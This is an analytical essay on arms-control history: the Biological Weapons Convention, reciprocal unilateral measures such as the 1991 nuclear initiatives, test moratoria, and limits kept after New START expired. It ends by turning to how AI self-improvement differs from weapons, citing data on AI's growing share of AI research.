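On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. He gave up relatively little, because the weapons were unreliable and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Many of his advisers also didn't want to encourage poorer countries to copy a cheap way of killing large numbers of people. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

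By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this agreement should not have existed, because neither side could check the other well enough from outside. The United States signed it because the weapons seemed of so little use that a violation wouldn't matter much, which is one of the reasons Perry gives for doing without verification. But the Soviet Union valued the weapons more than the United States did.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report that some Soviet officials believed Nixon had moved the American work into secret laboratories instead of ending it.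 Like the Americans, the Soviets had no good way of checking from outside.

Satellites photographed many of the Soviet sites, including a test range on an island in the Aral Sea, but could not show what the sites were making. A fermenter can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and the building around it looks the same from orbit either way. A data centre also looks the same from orbit whatever its computers are running. The Soviet work produced no seismic waves or radioactive debris, and there were no long-range test flights to listen to. If A's sources would catch only 10 per cent of such programmes instead of 70 per cent, hearing nothing from them would lower A's suspicion from 10 per cent to just 9.5 per cent.

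In February 1979, Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* said that the United States could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by violating the treaty. That was a reasonable claim about missiles. Two months later, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to give up biological weapons, thought the Soviet account plausible, and the two governments argued about the cause for more than a decade. Meselson later led the team that disproved the Soviet account by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

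The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and gave an insider's account of the programme, which had been expanding for about 16 years. The American and British governments pressed Gorbachev in private, partly because they didn't want to weaken him, and sent experts to four of the sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed and agreed to further visits, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

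In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would probably miss cheats and would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets.

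## Announced restraint that the other side matches

Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. A state can also announce a step of restraint on its own and invite its rival to match it, which is called a reciprocal unilateral measure. On 27 September 1991, for example, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells, and he called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Gorbachev promised to do that and more.

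A state takes a reciprocal unilateral measure when it restrains itself and invites its rival to do the same, without the two sides first settling terms as they would in a negotiated deal. A plain concession also gives the rival something it wants, but doesn't ask it to reciprocate. The measure can be a moratorium, which is a declared halt to an activity, but many go further, such as moving warheads into storage or dismantling them.

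The fullest study of the method is *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), by George Bunn, a former American arms control negotiator, and the historian David Holloway. They wrote it while the Russian and American legislatures were holding up several treaties, and proposed that the two presidents make cuts without treaties. Their definition is wider than the one above because it includes military cuts that a state makes to save money, with no particular expectation of a response, as long as they reduce its military power. That makes it easier to find examples, but harder to show that the two sides were influencing each other.

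### Whether to attach a condition

Bunn and Holloway contrast the unconditional first steps of Osgood's GRIT with conditional reciprocity, in which a state says exactly what it wants in return. Under GRIT, a state might take 50 warheads off its missiles and invite its rival to do something similar. Under conditional reciprocity, it would offer to take off 100 if its rival did the same. Conditional reciprocity is close to a negotiated deal, but without a signed agreement.

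In the nine American and Soviet cases that Bunn and Holloway examine, from 1953 to 1992, conditional offers of restraint were the most likely to get a response. A leader who makes one can tell critics at home that he isn't giving anything away, and a specific request is harder for the rival's bureaucracy to ignore. But Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional measure of the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis, so the talks may have mattered more than the conditions.

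Unconditional steps had both the worst and the best results. Between 1953 and 1961, Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration did nothing in return, saying that the Soviet economy had forced the cuts and that troops mattered little in a nuclear age. Khrushchev also made a matching step less likely by boasting about his missiles and promising to bury capitalism. In 1961, Kennedy responded to Soviet pressure on Berlin by calling up reserves and asking for more missiles, and Khrushchev then publicly abandoned his latest round of cuts.

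In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The withdrawals were larger than any NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. NATO responded by offering to limit its combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had refused to discuss before, and later gave up a new short-range nuclear missile. This was too little for many Soviet officers, who complained that the United States wouldn't limit its navy, where it was furthest ahead. Many of those who thought Gorbachev had given away too much supported the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

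### The initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The coup failed, but it left the Soviet Union close to breaking up. The country had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, and Moscow controlled them less tightly than its long-range missiles. They included artillery shells and land mines, which were small and widely scattered. Some of the weapons were in republics that might soon be independent.

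On 5 September Bush asked his advisers for new ideas on nuclear weapons. A small group worked out a plan, which Bush announced in a speech 22 days after his request. He telephoned Gorbachev the same day. Each side made a second set of announcements in January 1992, after Boris Yeltsin had replaced Gorbachev in the Kremlin.

| Date | Leader | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1991 | Bush | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range land-based missiles. Remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines. Take bombers, and missiles already due for dismantling, off alert. |
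| 5 October 1991 | Gorbachev | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, land mines and warheads for short-range missiles. Remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and submarines. Take bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert. |
| 28 January 1992 | Bush | Stop building B-2 bombers after the twentieth. Cancel a new small long-range missile. Stop making warheads for the newest submarine missiles. |
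| 29 January 1992 | Yeltsin | Stop building heavy bombers. Destroy a third of naval tactical warheads, and half of those for air-defence missiles and tactical aircraft. |

Bunn and Holloway estimated that the United States would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000, and that the Soviet Union would withdraw more than 10,000. The United States kept a few hundred bombs in Western Europe. Koch (2018) reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, a larger cut than in any other period of that length. Part of that cut came from long-range weapons that the United States was retiring anyway.

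A treaty would have come too late. The two governments negotiated START I for nine years before signing it in July 1991, and it did not take effect until December 1994. The Soviet Union ceased to exist three months after Bush's speech. The last tactical weapons left Ukraine in May 1992, though its president, Leonid Kravchuk, had stopped the shipments for several weeks that spring. Bush could order the American withdrawals as commander-in-chief, without asking the Senate. He also proposed to negotiate a ban on land-based missiles with several warheads, the kind that make a first strike most tempting. This led to START II, which Bush and Russian president Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993 but which never took effect.

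Gorbachev had his own reasons to act. Moscow was already removing tactical nuclear weapons from the outlying republics when Bush spoke, and would probably have continued. Bush's speech made it easier for Gorbachev to order the rest, because he could tell his generals that the Americans were going first. The naval weapons are the best evidence that each side was responding to the other. Washington had long refused to discuss limits at sea, and once Bush removed tactical nuclear weapons from American ships, Gorbachev did the same within days. Even this was a modest sacrifice for Washington, since many American naval officers thought the weapons were more trouble than they were worth.

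### What Russia finished and what it could not show

The United States had brought its weapons home by the middle of 1992 and took apart its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. Russia also brought its weapons back to its own territory, which was the most urgent step. It had planned to finish destroying its ground forces' warheads by 2000, but missed that date and blamed a lack of money. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, questioned whether Russia had kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry answered that Russia had almost finished, and that the initiatives were a goodwill gesture, not an obligation.

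Russia later claimed to have cut its tactical weapons by three quarters. Nobody outside Russia could check this, partly because Moscow had never published the number it started with. Outside estimates for 1991 run from about 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so a cut of three quarters would leave about 3,000 to 5,400 weapons.

The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed in 1990, turned Gorbachev's troop cuts and other concessions into legal limits and allowed inspections. Negotiators spent most of their time on definitions and an agreed count of each side's weapons. Bunn and Holloway regard such a treaty as the usual remedy for the weaknesses of unilateral measures, which create no legal duty, leave out details and rarely provide for verification. But in the autumn of 1991 there was no time to define and count every nuclear artillery shell.

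At first the lack of inspection did the United States little harm. It was safer once the weapons had left Ukraine, whether or not Russia destroyed each one, and it could have stopped its own cuts if Russia had done nothing. The lack of inspection caused more trouble later. The United States paid for a secure building to hold material from dismantled Russian warheads, and Yeltsin offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor it, but by 1998 talks had not produced an agreement on how to do this. In 2010 the Senate approved New START on the understanding that the president would seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons, but no limit on them followed. American agencies now usually estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 such warheads, a range too wide to be the starting point for a new limit.

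### The production cuts of April 1964

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so governments have often discussed limiting the production of both. On 20 April 1964 Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would make less of both. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, the new and earlier cuts together would lower production of plutonium by 20 per cent and of enriched uranium by 40 per cent over four years. Khrushchev made a parallel announcement in Moscow the same day, and Britain issued a statement the next day.

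Johnson had proposed the joint announcement on 9 March, and Khrushchev took more than five weeks to answer. He then promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors but gave no figure for uranium. He explained in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* that he would set the amount according to how much all of NATO produced, and that he knew nothing of France's plans. He called the step useful but limited, and "not a disarmament measure".

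Johnson would probably have made most of his cuts anyway. In January he had told Congress that the United States would close four plutonium reactors and produce a quarter less enriched uranium, even without an agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission recommended the further cut on 13 February, before he had asked Khrushchev for anything. Johnson called the materials "unneeded". Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, later wrote to him that the United States had closed seven of its fourteen plutonium reactors and cut uranium-235 production by two thirds. These cuts were much deeper than the ones Johnson had announced, which suggests that the United States had more of these materials than it needed.

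Britain did even less. Lord Carrington told the House of Lords that Britain had already reduced production to the minimum its own deterrent required, and claimed that "we led the way". Hansard (1964) also records that Lord Henderson, an opposition peer, welcomed the decisions but pointed out that any government could reverse its own decision and that there would be no inspection.

We know least about the Soviet side. Nuclear Engineering International lists two plutonium reactors at Seversk, in Siberia, that started up in 1964 and 1965 and ran until 2008. Khrushchev may have cancelled two others, but it is hard to tell whether he would otherwise have built them. The Soviet Union never declared how much material it made for weapons. Diakov notes in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011) that outside estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how hard the reactors ran.

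The US government considered letting inspectors see its closed reactors, but one of them, at Savannah River in South Carolina, was essentially the same as four that would keep running. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* from early 1964 record the worry that an inspection would reveal how the reactor worked.

So the exchange probably changed production very little. But it let each government present a decision it had made for its own reasons as a sign of goodwill, and Khrushchev suggested using the same method to withdraw troops from Germany. He fell from power that October, and this kind of cooperation stopped as the war in Vietnam grew.

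Still, the two sides could make parallel cuts even though they could not negotiate a halt. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) describes how Eisenhower wanted a complete, inspected halt to production, partly because it would preserve the American lead. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin asked why Moscow should accept one when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. In 1964 each side chose how much to cut, so neither had to accept the other's lead as permanent or give up anything it wanted to keep.

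### When the other side answers

The successful measures were ones each side could safely take alone. Bush's first step in 1991 would have left the United States secure even if Gorbachev had ignored it. Such steps are easier to take, but they are weaker signals. Khrushchev's troop cuts, for example, were large, but Washington could explain them as a way of finding workers for Soviet farms and factories.

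It also helps if the rival can see the first move. After Johnson suggested in 1967 that both sides limit their missile defences, American satellites showed that work had stopped at a site near Moscow that was two-thirds complete. This was evidence of restraint before negotiations had begun. Satellites could also monitor bombers and missiles in 1991, but they couldn't count artillery shells in a bunker. A matched step on AI would need to be as visible as the halted construction near Moscow.

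The leader making the offer has to be able to carry it out. Bush and Gorbachev could give orders to their own armed forces, and their defence ministries would obey. By 1992 Yeltsin could still give the orders, but he had trouble paying to have them carried out.

The two sides don't have to give up equal amounts. The Soviet Union withdrew more than twice as many tactical weapons as the United States because it had more of them in more dangerous places. Requiring both sides to take the same step can even prevent a match. When Jimmy Carter wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, he asked for Soviet restraint in some other area. The Soviet Union offered to renounce neutron bombs too, but it had none, so the United States refused. Each side needs to give up something the other values, and without negotiations they may disagree about what that is.

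### Was 1991 a unique moment?

A method that worked in 1991 may not work between governments that still regard each other as enemies. The Cold War was ending, the Soviet Union needed Western money, and Gorbachev had just survived a coup by the people most likely to object. Tactical nuclear weapons had also lost much of their purpose. NATO had kept short-range missiles and artillery shells in West Germany to stop a Soviet invasion. After reunification, many of those weapons could have reached only Germany itself, or Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were no longer Soviet allies. Most importantly, both presidents feared that somebody else would get hold of the Soviet weapons.

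The best reply is that rivals had used the method when relations were much worse. Kennedy and Khrushchev traded the removal of missiles from Cuba and Turkey after nearly going to war, and the cuts of 1964 followed within two years. In 1986 the US Congress banned tests of anti-satellite weapons against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, although the Reagan administration had wanted to go ahead.

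This reply shows that hostile states can match each other's restraint, but not that they will do so on the scale of 1991. The missiles in Turkey were nearly obsolete, and the 1964 cuts mostly removed surplus production. The very large cuts came only when both governments wanted the weapons gone and worried mainly about acting alone or too late, which made their situation something close to a stag hunt. A shared emergency could put other rivals in that position even if they remained hostile, but they would have to agree that it was an emergency.

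## Test moratoria and limits that outlive their treaties

Any later leader can end a test moratorium with a speech, so it is much easier to undo than the dismantling of a warhead. Some moratoria have lasted for decades anyway. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992, though no treaty in force bans it from testing underground. An earlier halt lasted less than three years.

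### The halt of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. In August the two countries offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, and they completed their own tests before then. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn and set off two more bombs in early November before it stopped. Eisenhower kept to the halt, although he could have treated these tests as a breach.

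The terms soon became looser. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, while Khrushchev promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

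Everyone could see the Soviet tests, but Washington had no warning it could act on, although Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July 1961 to prepare for them. The United States tested underground within two weeks but needed until late April 1962 to begin a series in the atmosphere, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. In March 1962, Kennedy told Americans that they had learned never again to offer an uninspected moratorium. He offered one 15 months later, but only for tests in the atmosphere, which the United States could detect by itself.

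The United States had also been defining "test" narrowly. During the halt, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out more than 30 experiments that American officials decided not to count as tests. In each one, a small amount of nuclear material fissioned, releasing less energy than a pound of TNT.

### Gorbachev's unanswered halt

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Reagan administration said that the Soviets had hurried through their tests before stopping, that it couldn't verify a ban, and that a country relying on nuclear weapons had to test them. It also wanted to test components for missile defence.

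In 1986 the Soviet Union let scientists working with a private American group set up seismometers near its main test site. This weakened the objection about verification but didn't change American policy, because the Reagan administration would have preferred testing to a mutual halt even with perfect verification. In Downs and Rocke's terms, this was deadlock, so a conciliatory gesture had little chance of working. Gorbachev did persuade some members of Congress, and the House of Representatives voted that summer to stop paying for most tests, but the measure never became law. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, three weeks after the first American test of the year.

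### Why the present halt has lasted

The Soviet Union tested for the last time in October 1990. In 1992 Congress forced a nine-month halt on a reluctant George H. W. Bush, and Bill Clinton extended it, even after China tested in October 1993. France resumed testing in 1995, met boycotts and protests around the world, and stopped for good after six tests. China carried out its last announced test in July 1996. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature that September, but it can't take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it, and some, including the United States and China, haven't. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times since 2006.

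The large nuclear powers have had less to gain from testing since the 1990s. The United States ran more than 1,000 tests, and it now studies its ageing warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. China ran only about 45, so it would probably learn more from another ten. Experts interviewed for Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would test too, which would help them catch up. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to maintain the moratorium as long as its rivals do.

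A large test is also hard to hide. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty, told Kommersant in November 2026 that more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories were ready. The network already sends data to the states that have signed the treaty. Inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect, but about 250 experts were rehearsing such a visit in Namibia at the time.

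### Accusations and preparations

Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Its foreign ministry said this restored the balance with the United States, which had never ratified it. Russia still operates its 32 monitoring facilities and sends their data to Vienna. In September 2026 the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Russia was keeping its moratorium but would respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a real nuclear test. Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026) also reports that she called American preparations a direct threat to the moratorium.

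She was referring to Trump's October 2025 order that the Department of War start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. As *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out, the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, so some people thought he meant missiles. The energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. A year later, the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive testing, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

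The United States also accuses China of already breaking the halt by setting off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in 2020, inside a cavity that muffled the signal. China denies it. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had raised the accusation with China in confidential talks and proposed installing radiation sensors and seismic instruments to check for tests. According to the same article, the international network can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, much smaller than the Hiroshima bomb but far larger than the secret experiments at Los Alamos.

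On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American warheads, described the experiment as non-nuclear. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* links it to the alleged Chinese explosion. Better sensors would make the testing halt easier to keep. An American nuclear test in response to the one China denies would be much more visible than that alleged test, and Russia might then feel obliged to test as well. "No tests" is a clear focal point only for explosions that the other side can detect, and the United States and China can't settle their dispute with the evidence they have made public.

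### Limits that nobody ratified

The 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers expired on 3 October 1977, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating its successor. A few days earlier, each had announced that it would keep to the old limits as long as the other did. When the Soviet Union later launched new submarines, it removed the missile sections from older ones to stay within the limits, and American satellites could watch the work.

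The successor, SALT II, limited each side to 2,400 long-range launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled to make room for a new one under the treaty's limits.

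The two sides disagreed about whether both were complying. The Soviet Union kept about 2,500 launchers and bombers because it considered the reduction to 2,250 dependent on ratification. The treaty allowed each side one new type of land-based long-range missile, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a second. The Soviet Union replied that the second missile was an improved version of an old one.

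In May 1986 Reagan announced that SALT II would no longer govern American decisions. The Senate had never approved the treaty, which would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway. On 28 November the United States put into service its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles, exceeding the treaty's combined limit of 1,320 on such bombers and missiles with several warheads. It could have stayed within the limit by retiring another old submarine. The extra bomber made almost no military difference, but many of Reagan's supporters wanted him to abandon the treaty.

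The Soviet Union protested but said it would keep to the limits for the time being. Breaking a limit openly and by a small amount did not end all restraint. Neither side rushed to build more, arms talks continued, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences remained in force.

Russia declared a unilateral moratorium after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, promising not to deploy such missiles on land in any region where the United States had none. NATO rejected the idea because it believed Russia had already deployed a missile that violated the treaty. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, later told Interfax that the moratorium was an example of how unilateral steps could keep relations predictable. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

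### New START's last years

By the time New START expired, the United States and Russia had gone almost six years without inspecting each other's forces. They stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in November 2022 Russia called off talks on resuming them. Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States announced that it would also stay within them, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*. Soon afterwards, an American official said that Washington had no evidence of Russian non-compliance (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

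On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The offer did not include inspections. Trump called it a good idea in October but never formally replied. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he wrote that he wanted experts to work on a better treaty instead.

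His administration objected mainly that New START left out Chinese weapons and Russia's shorter-range ones. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, pointed out the next day that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, had warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster if the United States started an arms race.

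### Was there a six-month understanding?

Some later accounts say that the United States and Russia informally agreed to keep the limits for six months. The claim comes from Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026), which cited unnamed sources as saying that Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, were close to a deal with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi. Two of the sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve it, and another confirmed the talks but not an agreement. The White House press secretary said she knew of no deal.

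The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed only that both sides saw the need for talks and would "take responsible positions". Asked about a six-month arrangement, he told reporters it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Fortune, 2026).

On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. A week earlier, his ministry had said that Russia no longer considered itself bound (Moscow Times, 2026). Lavrov also said he had reason to believe that Washington was in no hurry to exceed the limits. He may have been alluding to Abu Dhabi, but he did not claim to have a promise, and PBS quotes him as saying that Russia would judge by analysing American military policy.

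An August 2026 Kommersant article contradicts itself. Its background paragraph says that Russia and the United States agreed to six months, but its main text says that Washington wasn't interested in Putin's offer and that no talks were under way. A separate Kommersant article says that the two countries had no unwritten understandings either.

The envoys probably reached some kind of understanding, but there is no good evidence that either president adopted it. Russia had made a conditional promise that the United States had not publicly matched. Internazionale's *Russia says it won't breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026) says Trump "declined" Putin's offer, while others say he never answered. Both descriptions are defensible, since he sent no formal reply but publicly rejected an extension. The six months ended in August without the negotiations they were meant to allow, and Russia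 said it was still observing the limits.

### What the two countries have deployed

The best available estimates, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), are that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads and the United States about 1,770 in January 2026, just before New START expired, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. These totals can't be compared directly with the treaty's limit of 1,550, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, while SIPRI includes weapons stored at bomber bases.

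The figures for missiles are easier to compare. SIPRI estimated that Russia had 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, a total of 1,596, which is 46 above the limit before counting any bombers. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many warheads each missile carries, and if it is 3 per cent too high, Russia was within the limit on missiles alone. But the State Department had already reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit during part of 2024. The United States last published its treaty count in 2023, when it had 1,419 warheads.

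Russia may therefore have been slightly over the limit even while the treaty was in force, and its later claim to observe the limits is hard to check. 24 Kanal's *Россия развернула рекордное с 2017 года количество ядерных боеголовок* reports that SIPRI also found governments growing more secretive about their arsenals after the treaty expired. Neither country has publicly shown that the other has expanded its deployed forces since February.

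Lewis and Stein expected American submarines to return to sea with extra warheads that Russia would be unable to see. The navy had also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine to comply with New START, apparently reversibly. If it reopened all four on each of 14 submarines and put eight warheads on each extra missile, it would add 14 × 4 × 8 = 448 warheads. Work on the tubes might be visible in port, but extra warheads on existing missiles would not be. The limit of 700 launchers is therefore much easier to keep without inspectors than the limit of 1,550 warheads.

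### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin could have addressed these problems when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The first three points of their four-point declaration concern reform of the United Nations, the supply of petroleum products, and the International Criminal Court. The fourth repeats the Reagan–Gorbachev statement on nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the leaders to "maintaining strategic stability" without defining the term, and doesn't mention New START, nuclear testing, verification or any limit on weapons.

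The three governments published similar versions of the declaration that differ mainly in the order of names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). They still disagreed about what to negotiate. China, with more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, to make large cuts before it accepts any limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). Xi did propose regular high-level meetings and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. The day after the summit, Ryabkov told Interfax that the declaration might be a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon.

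### Limiting what states do

Limits on conduct can avoid some of the arguments over numbers. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. Dozens of states later made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against.

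Many countries could see if the United States broke its promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests, since the debris may stay in orbit for years. The United States also gave up little by making the promise. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite with a missile, and it has more satellites at risk from debris than any other country. But it can still own such missiles, test them against an empty point in space, and develop other ways to disable satellites. Russia and China want a wider treaty on weapons in space, and neither has publicly promised not to repeat its own destructive tests.

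In *A New Approach to Arms Control* (2023), Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams recommend "behavioral arms control" for a time when the great powers are unlikely to agree on numbers of weapons. The term covers measures that govern what states do with their weapons instead of how many they own. These measures can apply equally to countries with very different arsenals. China, for example, could agree to warn others before launching a missile without accepting a permanently smaller force. According to Kommersant, American officials proposed such warnings in their confidential talks with China. Each side would share the missile's type, the time and area of the launch, and the direction of flight, but could still launch whatever it wanted.

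Rules on conduct can also work for technology with more than one use. The interceptor that the United States fired at a satellite in 2008 was designed for missile defence, so a ban on owning anything that could hit a satellite would have banned some missile defences too. But a rule on conduct leaves the capability in place. A state that has dismantled its missiles needs years to rebuild them, while one that has only promised not to use them in a certain way can break that promise almost immediately. Such a rule is therefore more useful for preventing accidents and gradual escalation than for stopping an enemy that has decided to attack.

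The table compares these cases. Its ratings are judgements, and there are too few cases to prove a rule, but being able to see a breach was clearly not enough to prevent one, since the Soviet tests of 1961 and the American bomber of 1986 were both public. Breaking SALT II offered little military gain, but that did not save it, because Reagan's supporters wanted him to abandon the treaty for its own sake. The present test halt has been better protected because testing offered the United States little, and a president who resumed it would have faced opposition in Congress and in the states near the test site.

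| Case | Visibility of a breach | Gain from a breach | Domestic cost of a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958–1961 | High for tests, low for preparations | Large for a side that prepared secretly | Low in the Soviet Union | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–1987 | High for all but small tests | Moderate, since both sides wanted test data | Low in the Soviet Union | United States never joined; Soviet Union resumed |
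| Test halt since the 1990s | High, except for very small or muffled tests | Small for the United States, larger for China | Moderate in the United States, low in Russia and China | No openly declared test by the five largest nuclear powers since 1996; now in doubt |
| SALT I limits after 1977 | High | Small | Moderate while SALT II talks continued | Both sides largely complied until 1986 |
| SALT II limits | High for launchers and bombers | Small | Low for Reagan | United States exceeded them in November 1986 |
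| Russian moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, 2019–2025 | Moderate, since launchers are mobile | Moderate | Low in Russia | NATO rejected it; Russia ended it |
| New START limits after expiry | High for most launchers, low for warheads | Moderate | Low in both countries | Russia says it complies; no reliable public count |
| American halt to destructive anti-satellite missile tests | High | Small | Low to moderate | Dozens of states followed; Russia and China did not |

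## How AI self-improvement differs from a weapon

The halt to nuclear testing has lasted partly because the United States had little left to learn from another explosion. But each round of AI research still produces much better systems, and those systems now help with the next round.

To build a new model, researchers think of an improvement, write code to try it, and run small experiments. If these go well, they launch a large training run on thousands of chips, watch it for faults, and test the result. AI systems are taking over more and more of these steps. The idea of AI self-improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio,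 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

### How much of the research AI already does

The most quoted figures concern code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports that a typical Anthropic engineer now produces eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. But research speeds up less than coding does, because coding is only part of the work. If AI did 80 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only five times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

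Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

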